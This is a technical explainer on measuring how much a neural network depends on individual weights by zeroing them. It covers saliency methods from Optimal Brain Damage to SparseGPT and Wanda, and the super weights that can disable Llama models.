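# Measuring the importance of neural-network weights by erasing them

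## What it means to measure a weight by erasing it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts to improve the output. To measure how much a trained network depends on a weight, researchers set it to zero, run the network again and record how much worse the output gets. This is called erasing, deleting, zeroing or ablating the weight. Engineers use the resulting scores to compress networks by removing weights that make no difference. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their outputs, also treat the scores as evidence of where in a network an ability is located. This requires much stronger assumptions than compression does.

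### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero or close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A group of neurons with the same inputs has a separate weight for each input to each neuron. The weight matrix is a table of these weights, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input.

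Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, a list of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream is simply the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

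```
token            ->  vector x
attention heads  ->  x = x + (material from this and earlier tokens)
feed-forward     ->  x = x + (a result computed from this token's x alone)
    ... the last two steps repeat, layer after layer ...
final x          ->  a probability for every possible next token
```

An attention head computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one, then copies a transformed part of those tokens' vectors into the current token's stream. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, processes each token separately. Its first matrix maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has coordinates. Its last matrix, the down-projection matrix, turns their activations back into a vector of the stream's width. The weight in row 10, column 500 of a down-projection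 matrix therefore controls only how much neuron 500 adds to coordinate 10 of the stream. But every later layer takes its input from that stream, so zeroing this one weight can affect the rest of the model.

### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

"Worse output" needs a number, and the usual one is the loss. For a language model this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text of $n$ tokens. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, with an $n$-th root to correct for length, which works out as the exponential of the average loss:

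$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but this doesn't affect erasure experiments, which compare a model with itself.

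Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy is less sensitive than loss. If a deletion lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises but the accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy on MMLU also has a floor of about 25%, which is what a model would score by guessing among the four options for each question.

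### The erasure effect

The erasure effect of weight $i$ is the loss with that weight at zero, minus the loss of the intact network:

$$\Delta_i = L(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1},\, 0,\, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n) - L(w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

All the other weights keep their trained values, with no retraining before the measurement. The effect is positive if the network does worse without the weight and negative if it does better.

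A simple example is the network $y = 5a + 2b + c$, with weights 5, 2 and 1. We test it on two cases, using the squared difference between output and target as the loss. In the first case, $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=2$ and the target is 4. In the second, $a=0.2$, $b=2$, $c=1$ and the target is 5.

| Weight erased | Output, case 1 | Output, case 2 | Average loss | Erasure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | |
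| 5 (on *a*) | 4 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 (on *b*) | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 1 (on *c*) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Sorting by the last column ranks the weight on *b* first, then the one on *c*, then the one on *a*. The weight on *a* comes last even though it is the largest, because its input is nearly always close to zero and the little it does contribute is wrong. The numbers also depend on the test. On the first case alone, the weights on *b* and *c* tie at 4 and the weight on *a* has no effect. The effect of erasing several weights at once can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Erasing the weights on *b* and *c* together has an effect of 15.5, about twice that sum.

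Zero is a natural choice for the value of an erased weight, because a weight of zero passes nothing on whatever its input. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes a check on whether the damage comes from zero being an unusual value rather than from the loss of the weight. In this check, each deleted weight was replaced with the average value of its matrix. The averages were close to zero, at about 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced, and the resulting shift in the model's predictions differed from the shift under zeroing by a median of about 2%.

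In real models most single effects are minute. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured $\Delta_i$ for samples of weights in four small transformers, and the effects ran from above $10^{-3}$ down to below $10^{-6}$, where numerical noise swamps the measurement. One of their stronger weights, in a model of Python code, has an effect of 0.00042. The model's loss is about 2.34, a perplexity of 10.4, and erasing the weight would raise that perplexity by roughly 0.004. (There are drastic exceptions, the super weights, any one of which can ruin a language model's output when deleted.)

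An exact ranking also takes one run over the test text for every weight. At one second per run, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 220 years of computing. A thousand machines could finish in under three months, but they would produce only one ranking on one text, and the text a model can process in one second is not much for detecting effects in the fifth decimal place. Researchers therefore use methods that need fewer runs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of weights. Others erase larger parts of the model. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 2 to 4 billion weights, but only 234 to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons. Other methods, such as Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, estimate the effect from the slope or curvature of the loss without deleting anything.

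### Where the measurement comes from

The idea is older than language models. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit, meaning a neuron or an input, as

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without unit } i} - E_{\text{with unit } i}$$

where $E$ is the network's error on its training set. This is the erasure effect with a unit in place of a weight. They wanted it partly for trimming networks and partly for understanding them, since on opening a network up "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Looking for large outgoing weights would not do, they argued. Those connections may cancel one another, or feed units that are already saturated, or lead to units whose own outgoing weights are small. The unit may also be nearly constant, in which case a fixed number could replace it.

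In one of their experiments, they trained a network with four inputs whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input for a perfect score. The learned weights still followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and about zero, but the relevance was 5.36 for the first input and negligible for the rest.

Another experiment shows a weakness of any average score, which can be low either because a neuron does little or because it matters only in rare cases. The network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, and also in the single exceptional case where all four inputs were off. One hidden neuron came to handle the rule, with an estimated relevance of 1.49, and another the exception, with 0.17. Trimming would start with the second neuron, even though the network depends entirely on it in the exceptional case.

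Mozer and Smolensky were also surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required standard, even without retraining. This suggests that the network had spare capacity, which should protect it against damage. Segee and Carter tested this in 1991 by zeroing weights in networks before and after pruning by Mozer and Smolensky's method. According to Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, the pruned networks were not significantly more sensitive. The rise in error, plotted against the size of the deleted weight, looked essentially the same before and after pruning, so the extra units gave almost no protection against the loss of a weight. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, add that Segee and Carter warned that this does not always hold.

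A recent experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, pruned a small image classifier to various degrees, retrained it, and then zeroed random weights to imitate faulty hardware. With 40% of the remaining weights zeroed, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% for one pruned by 40% and 72% for one pruned by 80%. But the unpruned figure has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points over five runs, so the averages are weak evidence. The spread is more informative, because it shows that zeroing the same number of weights could be nearly harmless or ruinous, depending on which weights were randomly chosen.

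### Four claims that people draw from a large effect

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical example of a very harmful deletion. Zeroing five chosen attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, cut its performance by 40.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and by 1.0% on general tasks. People draw the same range of conclusions from such results, from weak to strong, whether the deleted part is a head, a neuron or a single weight.

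The weakest claim is *sensitivity*, which means that the output changes when these weights are erased. An erasure effect clearly larger than the noise is enough to establish this.

*Necessity* is the claim that a particular behaviour fails without them. The experimenter has to name the behaviour and show that it fails. A rise in loss is not enough, since the loss can rise while every answer stays right. The experiment also needs a control, because removing any five heads might do harm. In the Llama experiment, removing five random heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large, so the 40.6% drop is not just the effect of losing any five heads. Li and Subramani include this comparison in their definition of necessity. They delete the chosen parts, then an equally large random set of the same types of parts, and divide the difference in accuracy by the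 accuracy of the intact model. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% after the random deletion and 35% after the chosen one, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

A component can pass that test without being particular to the behaviour. Li and Subramani point out that it may be critical to one task only because it is critical to every task. The third claim is therefore *specificity*, that these weights serve this behaviour and not the others. Testing it requires measuring other behaviours, and the result depends on which ones the experimenter includes. In the Llama case, the 1.0% loss on general tasks is evidence of specificity. However, the same deletion cut performance on plain arithmetic by 60.2%, which suggests that the five heads serve calculation and that the word problems suffered because they involve calculating.

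The strongest claim is *storage*, meaning that the weights hold the content of the ability or fact, so that changing them would change the content. Deletion alone cannot show this, even when the damage is clean and specific. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's Python weight illustrates part of the problem. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" undid all the harm of erasing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid none. This shows when the weight matters but, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note, leaves open what it computes.

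Mozer and Smolensky's small network with a rule and an exception shows that erasing a weight can remove a rule even when other weights determine what the rule is. The neuron for the rule reaches the output through a single weight. Setting that weight to zero removes the rule and leaves the other neuron's connection untouched. By the tests above, the weight is necessary for the rule and specific to it. But the neuron's incoming weights make it respond to A and B together rather than to some other pair, and the deletion changes none of them. Putting any sufficiently large number of the right sign in the erased position restores the rule.

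## Saliency: estimating the effect of a deletion without performing it

A saliency score estimates a weight's erasure effect without deleting the weight. Researchers run the intact network, record a few quantities for each weight, and calculate how much deleting it should change the loss. For a large language model this takes seconds to hours, whereas deleting each weight in turn would take centuries. The main scores all come from the Taylor expansion of the loss and differ in which terms they keep.

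### The Taylor expansion of the loss

Suppose that every weight $w_i$ changes by some amount $\delta_i$. The Taylor expansion expresses the change in loss through the slopes and curvatures at the starting point:

$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) = \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the slope of the loss as weight $i$ alone changes, and the curvature $h_{ii}$ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight $i$ changes. The mixed term $h_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes, so it is non-zero when the two weights interact. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all the $h_{ii}$ and $h_{ij}$ terms.

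Deleting weight $i$ and leaving the others alone means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$ and every other $\delta$ to zero. The mixed terms then drop out, which leaves

$$\Delta_i \approx -w_i g_i + \tfrac12 h_{ii} w_i^2$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields all the $g_i$ in a single backward pass. The second derivatives are harder to compute because the full Hessian for a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

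For the network $y = 5a + 2b + c$ from the previous section, the two terms of the estimate add up to the true erasure effect, because the loss is quadratic in the weights and so has no higher-order terms.

| Weight | Gradient $g$ | First-order term $-wg$ | Curvature term $\tfrac12 hw^2$ | Sum (erasure effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (on *a*) | 0.2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 (on *b*) | 2 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
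| 1 (on *c*) | 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The simplest score is magnitude, the size of the weight. It gives the right order if all the gradients are zero and every weight has the same curvature. Here the curvature is 0.04 for the weight on *a* and 5 for the other two, so magnitude gives the wrong order. It ranks the weight on *a* as the most important, although deleting that weight would improve the network.

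The next score, weight times gradient, keeps only the first-order term. It is negative for all three weights, which amounts to a prediction that any of the deletions would help and that deleting the weight on *b* would help most. In fact that deletion does the most harm. The error comes from the second test case, where the output is 6 and the target is 5. Shrinking the weight on *b* slightly brings the output closer to the target. But this weight contributes 4 to the output, and without it the output is 2, much too low. In general, if the output exceeds the target by $e$ and a weight contributes $c$ to the output, deleting the weight changes the squared error by

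$$(e-c)^2 - e^2 = -2ec + c^2$$

The first-order score contains only the $-2ec$ term. If $e$ and $c$ have the same sign, it predicts an improvement, but the prediction is wrong whenever $|c|$ is more than twice $|e|$.

Training moves the weights toward a minimum of the loss, where every gradient is zero and the first-order score is therefore zero for every weight. Deleting a weight there can still raise the loss, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a deletion moves the weight all the way to zero. For example, the loss $(w-3)^2$ has zero slope at its minimum, $w = 3$, but setting $w$ to zero raises the loss by 9. The curvature term accounts for the whole increase, since $h = 2$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 3^2 = 9$.

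### Optimal Brain Damage

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla built a score on the curvature term. They wanted to delete the weights whose removal would raise the training error least, but thought that testing each deletion would be "prohibitively laborious". They derived the score from the full expansion by making three approximations.

The *extremal* approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the gradients are zero. The *quadratic* approximation ignores the higher-order terms. The *diagonal* approximation ignores the mixed terms, so that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs. What remains is the saliency

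$$s_i = \tfrac12 h_{ii} w_i^2$$

The diagonal approximation has no effect when only one weight is deleted and the rest stay fixed, because the mixed terms are then zero anyway. It matters when many weights are deleted at once. The extremal approximation assumes the network is at a minimum, where no curvature is negative, so the score can never identify a weight whose deletion would improve the network. In the small network above, the scores are 0.5, 10 and 2.5. They rank the weights correctly, but their sizes are wrong, and they don't show that deleting the weight on *a* would help.

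Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten and printed digits. It had 100,000 connections, but many shared the same weight, so it had only 2,578 free parameters. Even for this network, the full Hessian has about 6.5 million entries, whereas computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting those with the smallest magnitude first. Random deletion raised the error too much to plot on the same graph.

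Le Cun and colleagues also compared the actual rise in error with the predicted one, the sum of the saliencies of the deleted parameters. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network, and then diverged. They give two reasons for this. As more parameters are deleted, the neglected interactions between them make up a larger share of the total. The later deletions also involve larger parameters, for which the higher-order terms matter more. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no increase in error.

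This experiment supports using the score for compression, which involves removing the lowest-ranked weights. Researchers who want to find where a network keeps an ability need the highest-ranked weights, and for them the result is discouraging, because the prediction held only for the 800 parameters that mattered least. A Taylor expansion is accurate for small steps, and deleting a large, salient weight is a large step.

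### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Three years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal approximation because many of the mixed terms were as large as the diagonal ones in every problem they had studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also estimates the increase in error after the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate for the deletion, whereas Optimal Brain Damage assumes they stay fixed.

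This is a minimisation with a constraint. Among all changes $\delta$ that bring weight $q$ to zero, the method finds the one that raises the loss least:

$$\min_\delta \ \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_q = -w_q$$

Introducing a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $H\delta + \lambda e_q = 0$, where $e_q$ is the vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. So $\delta = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, and the constraint fixes $\lambda$ at $w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The best change and its cost are therefore

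$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

The first formula is the correction to the surviving weights, and the second is the saliency. If the Hessian is diagonal, the surviving weights don't change and the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

An example with two weights shows how much the scores can differ. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{\mathsf T}H(w-w^*)$, with its minimum at $w^* = (1, -0.8)$, where $H$ has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1.8. Because the off-diagonal entries are large, the loss depends mainly on the sum of the two weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes the loss little.

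| Deleted weight | Cost with the other fixed | Cost if the other readjusts | What the other weight does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.19 | moves from −0.8 to 0.1 |
| $w_2 = -0.8$ | 0.64 | 0.12 | moves from 1 to 0.28 |

Readjustment removes about four fifths of the increase in loss. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.20, less than deleting either one with the other fixed, because their contributions largely cancel. The two columns measure different things. The first is the erasure effect, which measures how much the trained network, as it stands, depends on the weight. The second measures how well a slightly different network could perform without it. The second column is useful to an engineer who wants a smaller model, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the existing model relies on, because a weight can be vital to a network and also easy to replace.

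The two scores always produce the same order when a network has only two weights, but they can disagree when it has more, as Hassibi and Stork showed on a network with nine. They trained it until it made no errors on XOR, where the output should be on only when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Pruning by magnitude would then delete $v_3$ first, one of the three weights leading to the output. Optimal Brain Damage would first delete $u_{22}$ and Optimal Brain Surgeon $u_{23}$, two weights leading into the same hidden neuron.

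Only the last choice, $u_{23}$, was harmless. With that weight deleted and the correction applied, the network still solved XOR perfectly without retraining. After either of the other deletions, even retraining could not bring the error back to zero. When Hassibi and Stork trained the network again from other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes picked a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. Because the test combined the deletion with the correction, it shows that the network can do without $u_{23}$ once the other weights have been adjusted, but not that erasing $u_{23}$ alone would have no effect.

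Optimal Brain Surgeon still relies on the other two approximations, that the network is at a minimum of the training error and that the error is quadratic around it. In the 1993 follow-up *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues pruned a network of 64 weights and ran into problems with both. Training the network to a minimum took too long, so they started from a point nearby. As a result, Optimal Brain Damage, which they combined with retraining after each deletion, did slightly better than Optimal Brain Surgeon at first, and the training error even fell below its original value. Optimal Brain Surgeon then did better, until it had removed 24 weights, after which it did badly. Hassibi and colleagues suggest that the quadratic approximation may have broken down there. Since it was impractical to train even 64 weights to an exact minimum, there is little reason to assume that a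 large language model is at one.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

To use these ideas on language models, researchers had to find a smaller problem than the whole Hessian. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, treat each weight matrix separately and replace the model's loss with the disturbance to that matrix's output. They run a small sample of text, the calibration text, through the model and record the inputs $X$ that reach the matrix $W$. They then look for a matrix $\widehat W$ with the required share of zeros that keeps the output as close as possible to the original:

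$$\min_{\widehat W}\ \lVert WX - \widehat W X\rVert^2$$

This makes two of the old approximations exact. The squared difference is a quadratic function of the weights, so there are no higher-order terms. It cannot be negative and is zero for the intact matrix, so the intact matrix is at a minimum whether or not the model has finished training. Every row of weights has the same Hessian, $XX^{\mathsf T}$ up to a constant factor, with one row and one column for each input to the matrix.

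Exact corrections would still be too slow, because each row loses different weights and would need its own matrix inversion. SparseGPT therefore works through the columns from left to right and corrects for each deletion only in the columns still to come, so that all the rows can share the same sequence of inverse matrices. It chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, using the score from Optimal Brain Surgeon. On a single GPU, Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in under 4.5 hours. They could delete 50 to 60% of its weights with a minor loss of accuracy. Deleting the smallest weights instead ruined the model once more than 30% of them were removed.

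Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a few months later, keeps the layer-by-layer approach but makes no corrections. Its score for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert$, the norm of input $j$, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the calibration tokens. The score follows from asking what a deletion does to the output. For each token, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}$ times the input. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, which is the square of the score. So Wanda's score ranks single deletions perfectly if what counts is the disturbance to the layer's output and the other weights stay fixed, a result that Ilin and Richtarik (2025), in *Thanos*, also state.

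Sun and colleagues point out that keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian reduces SparseGPT's score to Wanda's. Optimal Brain Damage is related to Optimal Brain Surgeon in the same way. In the small network above, the norms of the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.2, 2.24 and 2.24, and the scores are 1, 4.47 and 2.24. Squaring the scores and dividing by two, the number of test cases, gives 0.5, 10 and 2.5, the values in the curvature column of the table.

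The input norm matters in language models because their inputs differ greatly in size. In models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight on one of them can have a larger effect than a large weight elsewhere. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that this explains much of the failure of magnitude pruning. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 when they deleted the smallest half of the weights in each matrix of LLaMA-7B, but only to 8.86 when they deleted the smallest half of the weights on each input. Weights on the same input share the same input norm, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically.

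Neither SparseGPT nor Wanda measures how much a change in one layer's output affects the rest of the model. A small change in one layer's output may matter more than a large change in another's. Both methods delete the same share of weights from every layer, so they never have to compare weights in different layers. A search for the most important weights in the whole model does require that comparison.

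### How the methods compare now

In 2023 Wanda and SparseGPT looked equally good. With half its weights deleted, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 under Wanda and 7.22 under SparseGPT. Computing the scores took about half a second for Wanda and 203 seconds for SparseGPT. The choice of score still matters little in light pruning, because a model has plenty of weights it can spare. Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, deleted 20% of a model's weights with Wanda and had GPT-4o grade its reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The pruned model scored slightly higher than the intact one, with 2.63 against 2.50 in one setting and 2.30 against 2.23 in the other.

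Tests with heavier pruning and harder tasks reveal differences between the methods. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured how much of its original performance remained, averaged over general text, common sense, programming and mathematics. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) deleted half the feed-forward weights of Qwen3-32B, removing two out of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that current GPUs can exploit for speed. They tested the pruned model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following.

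| Test | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: LLaMA-7B, 50% deleted, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| Xu and colleagues: LLaMA-3.1-8B, 60% deleted, performance kept (%) | 100 | 9.5 | 34–38 | 40–59 |
| Lee and colleagues: Qwen3-32B, half of feed-forward weights deleted, average score | 71.7 | not tested | 19.0 | 60.3 |

The second row gives ranges because the results depend on the calibration text. LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 0.4% of its programming performance when SparseGPT pruned it using ordinary web text for calibration, and 52.3% when the calibration text was an even mixture of four kinds of text.

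SparseGPT is clearly the better way to compress a model this heavily, but several results suggest that most of its advantage comes from correcting the surviving weights rather than from ranking weights better. When Sun and colleagues used SparseGPT's score without the corrections, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity was 7.41 with weights compared output by output and 7.91 with weights compared across a whole matrix. Wanda's score gave 7.26 and 7.95, so the two scores ranked weights about equally well. At 70% sparsity, correcting the weights that survived Wanda's selection cut perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7.

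Lee and colleagues found something similar in a method that leaves half of the feed-forward neurons intact and deletes half the weights of the others. SparseGPT makes its corrections in the columns to the right, so it helps to put the intact columns last, where they can absorb the corrections. Qwen3-32B scored 70.8 on average with this arrangement, but 28.5 when the same neurons were left intact in their original places.

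In another experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the two questions from the two-weight example had different answers in a real model. They chose which neurons to leave intact using either a score like Wanda's, which led to an average of 70.8, or one like Optimal Brain Surgeon's, which led to 27.8. They suspect that the second score did badly because it assumes that other weights will readjust. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. A neuron may have a low score because its neighbours could compensate for its loss, so the score is a poor guide to which neurons must be left intact.

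### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Compression methods look for weights that a model can spare. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, use a saliency score to find the ones it can't. Their score, which they call WAG, is the first-order term that Optimal Brain Damage leaves out:

$$\text{WAG}_i = -w_i g_i$$

They show that, apart from the sign, this score is the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so it describes the effect of proportional changes in the weight. To first order, shrinking a weight by 1% changes the loss by 1% of the weight's score, and deleting the weight, a change of 100%, changes the loss by the whole score. But the theorem behind this estimate assumes that the proportional change is small.

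Datta and colleagues computed gradients on programming, mathematics and common-sense tasks for three models with 3 to 12 billion weights. They ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices together and deleted those with the lowest, the highest or the largest absolute scores. In LLaMA3.2-3B, accuracy on most of the tasks fell almost to zero after they deleted about 1,500 weights, or one in 2 million. They never deleted more than two weights per million in any experiment.

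Erasing the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute scores made Qwen3-4B respond to a word problem about a boy called Greg by repeating "Greg" over and over.

The controls were sets of the same number of weights, chosen by magnitude alone or by gradient alone. Deleting these did not cause consistent collapse, and Qwen3-4B still solved the problem about Greg. So the product of weight and gradient identifies something that neither factor does alone. However, most of the selected weights are in the last layers, and Datta and colleagues did not delete random weights of similar magnitude from the same layers, so it is unclear how much of the damage is due to the particular weights and how much to their location.

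The results also contradict the formula. The score is the predicted change in loss, so deleting the weights with the most negative scores should lower the loss. Instead, it wrecked the models, much as deleting the highest-scoring weights did. After losing the 4,000 lowest-scoring weights, Qwen3-4B responded to a programming task with an endless row of quotation marks and no code. Datta and colleagues report accuracy, not loss, and in principle both can fall together. But it is hard to believe that a model in this state gives correct programs a higher probability than before.

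The first-order score fails in the same way on the small network at the start of this section. The weight on *b* has the most negative score, −4, yet deleting it does the most harm, because its contribution is much larger than the error that deleting it would correct. In a language model, interactions between the deleted weights are a second possible cause. The formula adds up the weights' individual scores and leaves out these interactions, although 1,500 weights form more than a million pairs. Deleting the same weights one at a time and measuring the loss each time would show which cause matters more.

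The score can find critical weights even when its sign is wrong. For a single token, a weight's gradient is its input times the sensitivity of the loss to the neuron's sum. Multiplying this gradient by the weight gives the weight's contribution to the sum times that same sensitivity. A large score of either sign therefore means that the weight contributes a lot to a sum the loss is sensitive to, so removing it is likely to do damage. The sign shows only whether slightly reducing the contribution would help or hurt.

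A first-order score is better suited to changes smaller than deletion, such as rounding. Datta and colleagues also used the absolute value of WAG to choose which 5 or 10% of weights to keep at full precision, and rounded the rest to 4 bits. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved an average of 35.2% of programming tasks, compared with 34.8% using the score from Optimal Brain Surgeon and 29.2% with a random choice. For Gemma3-12B the figures were 53.3%, 52.4% and 52.3%, so neither score did much better than chance on the larger model.

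A large absolute score is thus a good reason to test a deletion. A small score is much weaker evidence that a weight is unimportant, because gradients from different tokens can cancel in the average, and at a minimum of the loss they cancel completely. The small network gives exactly the right answer in its first test case, so every gradient and every first-order score is zero there, yet deleting either the weight on *b* or the weight on *c* raises the loss by 4.

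## Critical weights: single deletions that disable a language model

Datta and colleagues needed to delete about 1,500 weights to disable LLaMA3.2-3B, but in some language models, deleting a single weight does comparable damage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named these "super weights" and partly explained how they work in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

### One weight in Llama-7B

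The super weight of Llama-7B is in the third layer's down-projection matrix, the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Yu and colleagues set this weight to zero and measured perplexity on the text datasets WikiText-2 and C4, and accuracy on seven benchmarks. As a control, they kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest of the other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

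| Llama-7B | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1 |
| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2 |

Converted to an increase in loss on WikiText-2, the effect of erasing the super weight is about 5.4, compared with 0.07 for erasing the other 7,000 weights together. The super weight's large size clearly doesn't explain why it is critical.

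Yu and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as guessing. This is roughly right, although blind guessing would average about 29% on these benchmarks. LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage, is the only one without answer options, and accuracy on it fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

The damaged model mostly predicts very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the deletion roughly doubled the probability of "the", and raised the probability of a full stop fivefold and a comma tenfold. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses such words. But common words are the best guess for any model that can no longer use the context, so the shift may be a symptom of the collapse rather than a sign of what the weight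 specifically does.

They also tried enlarging super weights by factors of up to 3. With a suitable factor, Llama-7B did very slightly better on some benchmarks (Winogrande rose from 70.0% to 71.1%) and slightly worse on HellaSwag. The exact value of the weight therefore seems to matter much less than its presence.

Yu and colleagues recount that Kovaleva and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2021 in BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model. BERT has outlier weights that emerge early in training and cause spikes at a few coordinates of its output vectors. Disabling these weights significantly worsened both the training loss and the results on later tasks.

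### Finding a super weight from activation spikes

Yu and colleagues' search for super weights needs only one run on one prompt, plus another run for each weight it finds. It relies on how a down-projection matrix $W$ computes coordinate $j$ of its output from the neuron activations $x_k$:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$$

If one activation and the weight on it are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum, and $y_j \approx W_{jk}x_k$. The weight can then be located from the two spikes:

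1. Run the model on a prompt. For each layer, record the largest value entering the down-projection matrix and the largest value leaving it.
2. Find the layer where both values spike. In Llama-7B this is the third layer.
3. Note the positions of the spikes. In Llama-7B, neuron 7003 spikes on the way in and coordinate 3968 on the way out, so the weight is in row 3968, column 7003.
4. Delete that weight and repeat the search until the large spikes have mostly gone.

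The search resembles Wanda's score, except that Wanda combines the inputs over a whole calibration text and this search looks for one extreme value.

| Model | Super weights | Stream coordinates they write to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 3968 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 5633 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2533 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1764 |
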